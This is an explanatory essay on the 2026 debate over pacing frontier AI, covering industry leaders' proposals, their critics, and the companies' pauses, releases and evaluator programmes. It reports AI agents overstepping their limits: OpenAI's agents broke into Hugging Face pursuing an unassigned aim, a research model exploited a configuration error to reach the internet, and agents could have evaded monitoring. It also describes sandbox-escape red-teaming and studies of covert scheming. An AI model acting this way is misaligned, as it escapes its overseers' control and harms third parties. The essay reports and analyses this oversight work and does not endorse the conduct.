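Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. He proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. The AI industry would pay for the new body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it running within months, ideally before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)).

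The body would set benchmarks, and any company whose model reached the required scores would count as a frontier developer. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that companies would at first voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release, so that the body could test it for security, biological and other threats and for ways around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Developers below the frontier, such as most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

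In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies "if deemed necessary". Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* described this as potentially "a mandated pause", which is stronger than his wording. Hassabis did not say what level of danger would justify a slowdown, who would decide, or whether a company could refuse.

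FINRA has power because American law requires nearly all stockbrokers to join it, and it can fine or expel them. A voluntary AI body would lack that power over companies, so it probably could not impose a slowdown before the mandatory stage. Even then, its main check would come just before release, which leaves the same gap as Amodei's June plan.

The other obvious difficulty is China, which has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries. ITPro doubts that foreign companies would submit to an American body, since the only incentive Hassabis offers is access to the American market. Market access might persuade a Chinese company that wants American customers, but not one that sells mainly in China.

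Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* reports that Altman called the plan "a thoughtful proposal". Musk described it in almost the same words, but neither man's praise committed his company to join. Hassabis was similarly careful when he replied to Amodei in September. He said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work, and he linked it to his own standards body. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, but Hassabis made no such promise in the reply that Yeni Şafak reports.

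### Suleyman on containment

In *The Coming Wave*, which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar in 2023, Suleyman used "containment" to mean the ability to monitor, limit, control and, if necessary, shut down a technology. He was not optimistic about achieving this, because useful technologies have nearly always spread. He also saw a dilemma, because uncontrolled AI and synthetic biology might lead to catastrophe, but surveillance strict enough to prevent one could create a dystopia.

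Suleyman proposed ten steps, including safety research, audits and international treaties, and did not expect any of them to be enough alone. One was to slow development through choke points, such as the few companies that make advanced chips, to allow more time for the other steps. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, he told reporters that he did not rule out a pause, and that people would have to consider one seriously within about five years.

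In November 2025, Suleyman was leading Microsoft's effort to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that he set up a new team for it that month and promised advanced AI that would serve people. He described systems that would stay within set limits and focus on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. He rejected the idea of a race to artificial general intelligence, and admitted that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how people could contain a superintelligence.

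An excellent diagnostic system would not be a superintelligence in the sense of the 2025 statement, so if Microsoft built only such tools, Suleyman's programme would be compatible with the ban that Hinton and Wozniak want. But Microsoft also needs strong general-purpose models because it wants to depend less on other companies' AI. It is therefore under commercial pressure to build the broad systems that Suleyman says he wants to avoid.

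In December 2025 Suleyman said that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might run away from its makers. He has not published a test for when a system has reached that point. More recently, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Microsoft's AI chief, presumably Suleyman, thinks different companies' perplexity scores cannot be compared directly. Pachocki accepts that such comparisons are difficult, so this objection does not amount to rejecting common limits. It is unclear whether Suleyman would support them with a better measure.

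### The five questions

| Person | What harm? | What cause? | What action? | Who must act? | When does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Loss of control; power in too few hands | AI beyond human understanding, or one developer too far ahead | Pacing, and limits on superintelligence relative to people | Companies, with a federal framework and international coordination | Limits rise as safety improves and people become more capable |
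| Jakub Pachocki | Loss of control, and attacks by AI agents | Capabilities that outrun alignment and monitoring | Voluntary slowdowns, then mandatory safety standards | Companies first, then auditors, governments or international bodies | Slowdowns until shared standards exist; each limit until a milestone |
| Demis Hassabis | Cyberattacks, biological threats and a badly handled arrival of general AI | A commercial and geopolitical race | Testing before release; a coordinated slowdown if necessary | A US-led standards body | No stated condition |
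| Mustafa Suleyman | Catastrophe from misuse or loss of control; oppressive surveillance | Technology that spreads faster than people can contain it | Containment, and AI with built-in limits | Companies and governments | No stated condition |

### Promises and expressions of support

| Person | What he has committed his company to | What he supports without a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Evaluators with employee-like access; never building superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control | Common limits on capability; a federal framework |
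| Jakub Pachocki | Withholding further scaling "as needed" | Voluntary slowdowns across the industry; mandatory standards |
| Demis Hassabis | Nothing specific in his reply to Amodei | A standards body; a pause that everyone joins |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Dropping any system that might escape control | A pause at some point, which he did not rule out in 2023 |

Altman's promise to give evaluators access is the easiest to check, because the evaluators can report whether they got it. The promises by Pachocki and Suleyman depend on a company's judgment of its own systems, as does Altman and Brockman's promise that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A company could break any of these three promises without outsiders being able to prove it.

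## Executives and investors who oppose a general slowdown

Marc Andreessen, Yann LeCun, Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Chamath Palihapitiya and David Sacks oppose slowing the whole AI industry, but for different reasons. Zuckerberg and Sacks don't mind if a company holds back on its own, whereas Andreessen considers any delay harmful.

President Trump largely agrees with them. Alberto writes that when Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Trump refused with some swearing, and Altman hinted that a deal could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize. The administration's June testing order and September accord do not limit how fast anyone develops AI. While Trump holds this view, a binding federal slowdown is unlikely.

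### Andreessen: delay costs lives and growth

Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and now runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that human intelligence lies behind nearly every improvement in living standards, so a technology that adds to it should improve medicine, science and education. He went further four months later in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling the resulting deaths "a form of murder".

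He also argues that economic growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it because rich countries' populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create. If AI follows the same pattern, a slowdown would hurt the public far more than the companies.

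Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives AI could end. The first objection is weaker now that scientists use the general-purpose models a pause would hold back. Amodei himself accepts that delay leads to deaths.

Whether a delay would save more lives than it lost depends on how much it would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths. The world has about 8 billion people, so by this rough calculation the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Andreessen would put the reduction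 at roughly zero, because he thinks the danger is imaginary.

In his June essay he called the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error". He argued that AI has no goals because it is mathematics and code. He also complained that people who feared it had offered no testable hypothesis and could not say how anyone would recognise the danger approaching.

That complaint was reasonable in 2023. The Hugging Face break-in has since weakened part of it, because OpenAI's agents pursued an aim nobody had given them, even though they are not alive. The break-in does not show that AI could cause extinction, but it is evidence against Andreessen's argument that software could not have any aims of its own.

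Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed an inconsistency in it. Andreessen promises AI tutors with infinite patience and compassion, but insists that AI is only code when he discusses its risks. Jacobs also points out that Andreessen accuses AI safety researchers of being paid to spread fear without mentioning that he profits when AI succeeds.

Andreessen was still optimistic about AI in 2026. In the spring he called stories of AI job losses "all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom", according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*. A month later he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that programmers would oversee thousands of bots, and that bots never get sick or complain to human resources. He said the programmers he knew were working longer hours than ever because AI had made them so productive.

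His manifesto relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain from specialising even if someone else is better at everything. This implies that people would still have useful work, but not that it would pay a living wage if machines did the same work very cheaply. Recent layoffs do not settle the matter either, since Meta can cut 8,000 jobs in a year when total employment rises.

### LeCun: language models will not reach human intelligence

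LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. In March 2023 he declined to sign the pause letter because he disagreed with its premise. That June he told reporters that people would simply not build a system if they realised it was unsafe.

He thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan, all of which even a cat has. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in roughly as much data through the eyes as the largest models have read as text, and has learned far more from it about how objects behave. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

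LeCun's best-known technical argument is that a language model's errors compound as its answer gets longer. The model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, an answer of *n* tokens has a (1 − *e*)^*n* chance of staying correct. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none.

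The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't fit recent models well. Models recover from errors when they can run their own code, see that it fails and try again. Claude could hardly lead a quarter of Anthropic's research and development if every mistake were final. Alberto also mentions a solution that OpenAI says one of its models found to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. LeCun underestimated how far language models could go in programming and mathematics.

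LeCun may still be right about the rest. Neither field requires much understanding of the physical world, and in Anthropic's tests, Claude was much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to do next. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which works on "world models" that learn to predict the consequences of an action in outline, without predicting every word or pixel. He has staked his career on his forecast, which suggests he believes it but also gives him a reason to defend it.

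A slowdown could still be necessary even if LeCun is right. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were well short of human intelligence as he defines it. And if world models work as he hopes, his own company could one day have to decide how fast to proceed. LeCun responds that engineers can build limits into such a system from the start, just as they gradually made jet engines reliable. He also thinks a desire to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence, whereas Hinton expects AI to seek control merely because control is useful.

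### Huang: safety is a job for engineers

Huang's company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips that train frontier models. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Huang told a conference in September that safety was an engineering problem and not a legal one. He argued that because people build AI, they can control it, which reduces the need for new rules or a slowdown. He added that companies should release a product only if they are confident it is safe, and that the market would hold them to account.

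In a January 2026 podcast interview, Huang complained that respected people had done harm by spreading a "doomer" story about AI, which he thought discouraged the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. In Paris in June 2025, he accused Amodei of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying so. Huang's own view was that the way to make AI safe was to develop it in the open, where others can examine it.

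He has a good point about engineering, since better training methods and monitoring would do more to prevent another Hugging Face incident than a law forbidding one. But governments inspect aircraft and bridges, which are engineering problems too. His claim that people can control whatever they build is much weaker, because OpenAI built the agents and their test environment and still took more than a week to stop them. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #191* in late October that there had been "quite a few misalignment incidents", so the July break-in was not an isolated accident.

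The record of 2026 supports Huang better on openness. The public knows about the agents' behaviour largely because OpenAI let outsiders investigate, but the public cannot fully check METR's assessment of Anthropic. "Open" can also mean releasing a model for download, which lets researchers study it closely but lets criminals remove its safeguards. A company could open its records to investigators without releasing its models for download.

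Nvidia would sell fewer chips if companies trained less, and open models bring it more customers because anyone who runs one needs hardware. Huang would probably believe in AI regardless, but he has a financial interest when he judges how much of it the world needs.

### Zuckerberg: each company can set its own pace

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Zuckerberg wrote that every AI company already had the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces his post. He argued that a company that neglects alignment will fall behind because nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions, and that companies are also liable for harm their models cause. He recommended independent evaluators, which he said Meta already used in several areas, and told other companies they could "just do this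 too".

His example was Meta's AI agent, Muse, which the company had held back for several months to make it safer and more secure. He wrote that Meta had done this without first asking its competitors to do the same. This is a fair criticism of people who will slow down only if everybody does, and it also shows that a company can give up some months of sales without being ruined.

The delay is less useful as a model for slowing AI, because Zuckerberg held back a product and there is no sign that Meta trained its models more slowly. He later explained that Meta already had a version that was "quite good" and spent the extra months on privacy and security, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*. The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned* reports that in July Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, told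 staff that the next model was in training with about ten times the computing power of Muse Spark, which Meta had released in April. It also reports that Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on infrastructure that year.

Zuckerberg's one promise about development was to devote the "significant majority" of Meta's computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. He gave no percentage. If Meta kept back a fifth of a $145 billion infrastructure budget, it would still have $29 billion worth of infrastructure for any research it chose.

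His argument from incentives works best for faults that customers can see, but nobody outside OpenAI could have avoided its unreleased models by choosing a competitor. Liability also has a limit, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, however great the damage. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives produced the race, and that regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He also distrusts Amodei's plan, because Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares.

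Wang went further than Zuckerberg. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him saying that alignment "can be the gating factor for scaling" as Meta nears the frontier. If Meta acted on that, it would pace itself much as Amodei wants, but no outsider could enforce it.

By October, Meta had become more important to the argument over a slowdown. In *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) suggested that coordination fails if one participant refuses to comply, and that Zuckerberg would refuse. She may have exaggerated how close Meta was to the frontier, since Mowshowitz considered its latest model, Muse Wonder, oversold. Her reasoning is still a problem for any voluntary agreement, and both opponents of pacing and supporters of a law can use it.

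### Palihapitiya: limits would hurt open models and competition

Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive, runs an investment firm and hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks and two others. He worries about how restrictions would affect open models and competition. In October 2025 he said on the podcast that his software company had moved much of its work to Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, because it performed better and cost far less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He was also an early investor in Groq, whose chips ran the model.

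In 2023, Andreessen argued that AI safety rules would end up protecting the largest companies. He compared AI regulation to the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which "Baptists" supported because they sincerely believed alcohol was ruining society and "bootleggers" supported because they sold illegal drink. In his view, the bootleggers usually win. He wanted no regulatory barriers to open models "whatsoever". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applied the argument to pacing, warning that only rich companies could afford to comply and that open models might be Anthropic's most serious long-term competition.

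The version of pacing that Amodei published in November would exempt companies well behind the frontier, which meets part of the objection. It would still seriously hinder an open model that caught up. Officials could order Anthropic to stop using a model internally, but nobody could enforce that order against thousands of people who had downloaded an open one. A cautious regulator would therefore have a reason to forbid the release of the strongest open models, and a ban would leave customers like Palihapitiya with fewer cheap alternatives.

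Leaders can support both restraint and open models. In a September post, Microsoft head Satya Nadella backed independent auditors and asked for a frontier where closed and open models could both thrive, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

Palihapitiya once proposed something close to what Amodei wants now. In April 2023 he wrote that new drugs, aircraft and securities all need government approval, and that AI would need a similar approval body. Sacks disagreed with him on the podcast at the time.

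### Sacks: slow down, but do it yourselves

Sacks is an investor who was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He accepts that loss of control and mass unemployment are legitimate worries, but said in May 2025 that people were exaggerating them beyond the evidence. That October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

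In August 2026 he attacked the idea of testing models before release, which he associated with Amodei and Hassabis. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval and China would win. He noted that regulators can take years to approve a new drug or aircraft. Hassabis's plan allows only 30 days, but even that could matter to a company that releases models as often as Google does.

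A month later, Sacks surprised people by telling Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes most of his post. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly" on the most capable AI, so they could set the pace of frontier development without anyone's permission. He said they did not need an exemption from competition law, an approval process that replaced product liability, or evaluators to police companies that were further behind. He also thought restraint would be good business after the Hugging Face break-in, because customers want reliable products and a damaging cyberattack could lead to enormous claims.

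He was right that the companies could start without Washington. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would not wait for a competition exemption or a law, and in November Anthropic postponed a training run. But the longer a company waits alone, the more likely a competitor is to overtake it. By October, both Google and Meta had new models that they hoped would put them ahead.

Sacks's warning about China is also hard to reconcile with his advice. If Anthropic and OpenAI really are the only companies at the frontier, a voluntary slowdown by both would shrink the United States' lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. The difference is that the companies could end a voluntary slowdown whenever they chose. Sacks sees that as an advantage, while people who doubt the companies see it as the main weakness.

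Amodei later met him partway on liability, which his proposed law would not replace.

Sacks also disputes the independence of METR, Amodei's example of an embedded evaluator, because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative claims that METR receives some funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It also says that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Such ties strengthen the case for having someone outside the company choose its evaluators, but they do not show that METR's findings are wrong.

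Sacks has since said, in remarks that circulated on 1 December, that his biggest worry was a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein" and was referring to Anthropic. His fear of losing control of AI resembles Hinton's and Amodei's, but he blames one company's choices rather than the speed of the industry.

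### Which arguments rest on facts, and which on values

Of the six arguments, LeCun's depends most on factual claims, and progress in programming and mathematics has already weakened it. Sacks and Palihapitiya rely more on a judgment about power. They would rather accept the risk of a careless company than the risk of a regulator that favours the largest companies. More evidence about AI would not necessarily change that preference.

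| Argument | What evidence could settle | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen: delay costs lives and growth | How many lives a delay would cost, and how far it would reduce the risk | How to weigh likely benefits now against a smaller chance of losing everything |
| LeCun: present systems won't reach human intelligence | Whether language models go on gaining abilities he says they lack | How cautious to be while experts disagree |
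| Huang: engineers can make AI safe | Whether companies find serious faults before they do harm | Whether the public should have a say in risks that companies consider acceptable |
| Zuckerberg: each company can set its own pace | Whether customers and courts punish faults inside a company | How far to trust a company to judge itself |
| Palihapitiya: limits hurt open models and competition | How much the rules would cost newcomers and open developers | Whether wide access is worth losing the ability to recall a model |
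| Sacks: voluntary restraint without Amodei's framework | Whether companies slow down for long enough without a law | Whether government power or company power is the greater danger |

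## What the companies did while their leaders urged caution

Sacks told the leading AI companies that they could slow down whenever they liked. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back some training and releases but kept building more capable models. Google released four frontier models in about five weeks that autumn.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, and again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, tightened its security and started again on 1 October. Work on weaker models could continue. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the second pause lasted 11 days at most.

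While training was paused, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access when training resumed. The tests also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on, which could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems.

OpenAI stopped because its containment had failed, and it decided for itself when the repair was good enough. Pacing development is a larger commitment than stopping for a repair. Findings that METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October gave reason to want an outside check on OpenAI's decision. Earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every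 weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. A company that cancels a release loses sales but can still use the model in its own research.

By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who counted the Hugging Face break-in among 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested his claims.

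### Anthropic's delay

After incidents of its own, Anthropic halted some cyber evaluations and paused some of its model training environments. In its most publicised act of restraint, it postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, though smaller research projects are continuing.

The staff transfers that came with the delay may slow Anthropic more than the delay itself. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of people to safety and security, mainly from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models. Those teams will still be smaller in January. Anthropic has also begun requiring tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models, and is reviewing its training data and exercises.

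Anthropic is holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. Customers had received two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's newsletter article, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. The company never published the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day training begins. But the article also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, which said it was delaying pretraining of a new model "for more than a month". Companies can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus, so the delay is probably real. The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve the next one is harder to confirm,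 because the company decides which work counts as safety research and has not published a log.

The six-week delay is also short compared with the months of development before it. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, at least one of them in the weeks around or after Amodei's call for pacing on 12 September. The company can keep using those models during the delay. It gave up more in an earlier case. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead.

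### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic has kept its promise on embedded evaluators more fully than OpenAI has. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed.

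*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review, because METR had agreed to write it under older, worse terms. Anthropic removed nothing from it. However, METR had only the company's internal report to work from, so it could judge Anthropic's reasoning but couldn't check much of the evidence.

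METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is developing AI, which the company heavily redacted, is also separate from the new programme. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that the work began earlier. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The same problem will recur whenever evaluators study AI research, because the best evidence of danger may also be the most useful to a competitor.

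Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, the consulting firm, is at an early stage. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, but it is reportedly paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, too little to make Accenture dependent on Anthropic, since it takes in about $70 billion a year. The payment could still influence the staff who manage the contract.

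OpenAI named its evaluators a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

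OpenAI's evaluators have less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the two can discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that conversations with staff help evaluators learn what they have missed. The notification rule is also likely to discourage the employees with the most to say from contacting Apollo.

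Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of an evaluator's team, and that METR's study will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but its account of these limits relies largely on announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI is also sharing source code, training data and unfinished versions of its models, which outside testers seldom see. The verdict in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) seems the fairest. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but says it does not fulfil Altman's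 promise. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as a way of meeting its commitments under a White House accord, without mentioning Altman's 12 September pledge.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to keep internal controls on their AI, work with outside auditors or evaluators, and make a board committee responsible for the subject. The Associated Press reported that Trump described this as companies policing themselves.

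The accord is voluntary, and a company can leave it. Congress did not pass it, so it creates no legal duties, and no official can fine a company for ignoring it. At most, a regulator might argue that a company deceived the public by breaking a promise it made openly.

The accord is also easy to comply with. Anthropic and OpenAI both link their evaluators to it, although one lets METR publish without approval and the other restricts whom Apollo may talk to. A company could comply by hiring a friendly auditor for a narrow study. Amodei writes that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry" to his own plan. This is true of the evaluators, but his plan also asks companies to slow down, and the accord does not limit the pace of development.

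The accord may still have been useful. Google, Meta and xAI had not promised Amodei any embedded evaluators, and the accord at least gives journalists and legislators a public commitment to hold the companies to.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, seven months before Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's abilities to the safeguards the company needs. It removed a pledge, in place since 2023, to pause if those safeguards were inadequate.

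Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The company also said that it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the government had become less willing to regulate.

These are real difficulties, but Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the pledge. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as competition became closer. Amodei's proposed law would in effect restore the pledge for every company, with officials deciding when it applied, which is consistent with the view that no company should have to stop alone. But until Congress acts, Anthropic's policy protects the public less than it did in 2025.

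In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' findings. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed. Under the old policy, such a finding would have immediately raised the question of a pause. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands.

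### What sped up

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, as measured by an index of test scores, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that most of the acceleration came from AI itself and that more computing power was not the cause. Staff using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These productivity figures come from informal polls and interviews, and earlier staff estimates had been too high.

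Much of the acceleration had happened before Amodei spoke in September and was one of his reasons for speaking, so it does not prove that he was insincere. He also warned that progress would "still seem fast" under pacing. But METR found no sign of a serious obstacle to further acceleration, and a six-week delay does little to offset a doubling.

The companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. A release brings in money for the next model and gives competitors something to match, though it does not necessarily speed up research, because the model already exists. Google then released its four Gemini 4 models. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Hassabis, who had just supported Amodei, has announced no delay in response.

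The companies' spending fits the same pattern. Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and Anthropic's share offering came to $81 billion, according to Tech Trenches. Companies can use computing power to serve customers or study safety as well as to train larger models, so these sums don't indicate how fast research will go. But they make a long pause more expensive, because a company has to pay for its data centres whether or not it trains anything in them.

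| Date (2026) | Company | What it or its leader said | What it did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Amodei had asked for voluntary safety work and limited rules in January | Dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 12–22 September | Anthropic | "We must slow the pace" | Released Opus 5.5 | Amodei; Tech Trenches |
| 15 September | Meta | Every company can train its models safely by itself | Had held back its Muse agent for months, while a larger model was in training | Zuckerberg's post |
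| September to 1 October | OpenAI | Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier | Paused training of its most capable models for up to 11 days | The Straits Times |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Had promised embedded evaluators | Announced METR's employee-like access | Anthropic |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Hassabis had said Amodei's essay pointed the right way | Released four Gemini 4 models | Freedom Bunker |
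| 9 November | Anthropic | Its call for pacing still stood | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Tech Trenches |
| 16 November | OpenAI | Had promised employee-like access | Named four evaluators with narrower access | OpenAI |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Asked Congress for a speed limit | Announced a delay of at least six weeks, still in force in December | Mynavi News |

### Are the warnings good for business?

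Critics have cited this record to accuse the companies of wanting to capture their regulators or get publicity, and to accuse Anthropic of wanting to sell shares. Different evidence would support each of these accusations.

A company seeking regulatory capture would likely favour rules that hurt newcomers more than itself, and would try to write those rules. Amodei's proposal partly fits this description, because he wants tests, evaluators and waiting periods that a company with $81 billion can easily afford, while a smaller rival would have to pay for them just as it caught up.

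The economist Alex Tabarrok has replied that regulatory capture does not fit the calls for caution, and there are good reasons to agree. An industry that controls its regulator usually wants to be left alone while paperwork burdens its competitors. But the law Amodei describes would exempt companies well behind the frontier and let officials stop Anthropic's own training. It would also leave Anthropic open to lawsuits and stricter state rules.

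A cartel would be a better comparison. If every leading company had to slow down together, each could spend less on its next model and keep selling its current one. Anthropic could therefore profit from even a strict slowdown, as long as it bound everyone. On that theory, though, it had no reason to delay training by itself, move staff away from its research or give METR the right to publish embarrassing findings. Those steps are small enough that a cynic could say Anthropic took them to make itself believed.

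The most damaging evidence against Anthropic is the draft bill it promoted in Congress, which Politico reported on 16 October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents, including parts of a California law that Anthropic had supported in 2025. An Anthropic policy official said soon afterwards that the company would change the wording on state laws.

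The draft would have done little to keep out newcomers, so it is not strong evidence of capture in Andreessen's sense. It supports the simpler complaint that Anthropic asked for less in private than Amodei did in public. Amodei published his stronger proposal six weeks later, perhaps because he had changed his mind or was responding to the criticism.

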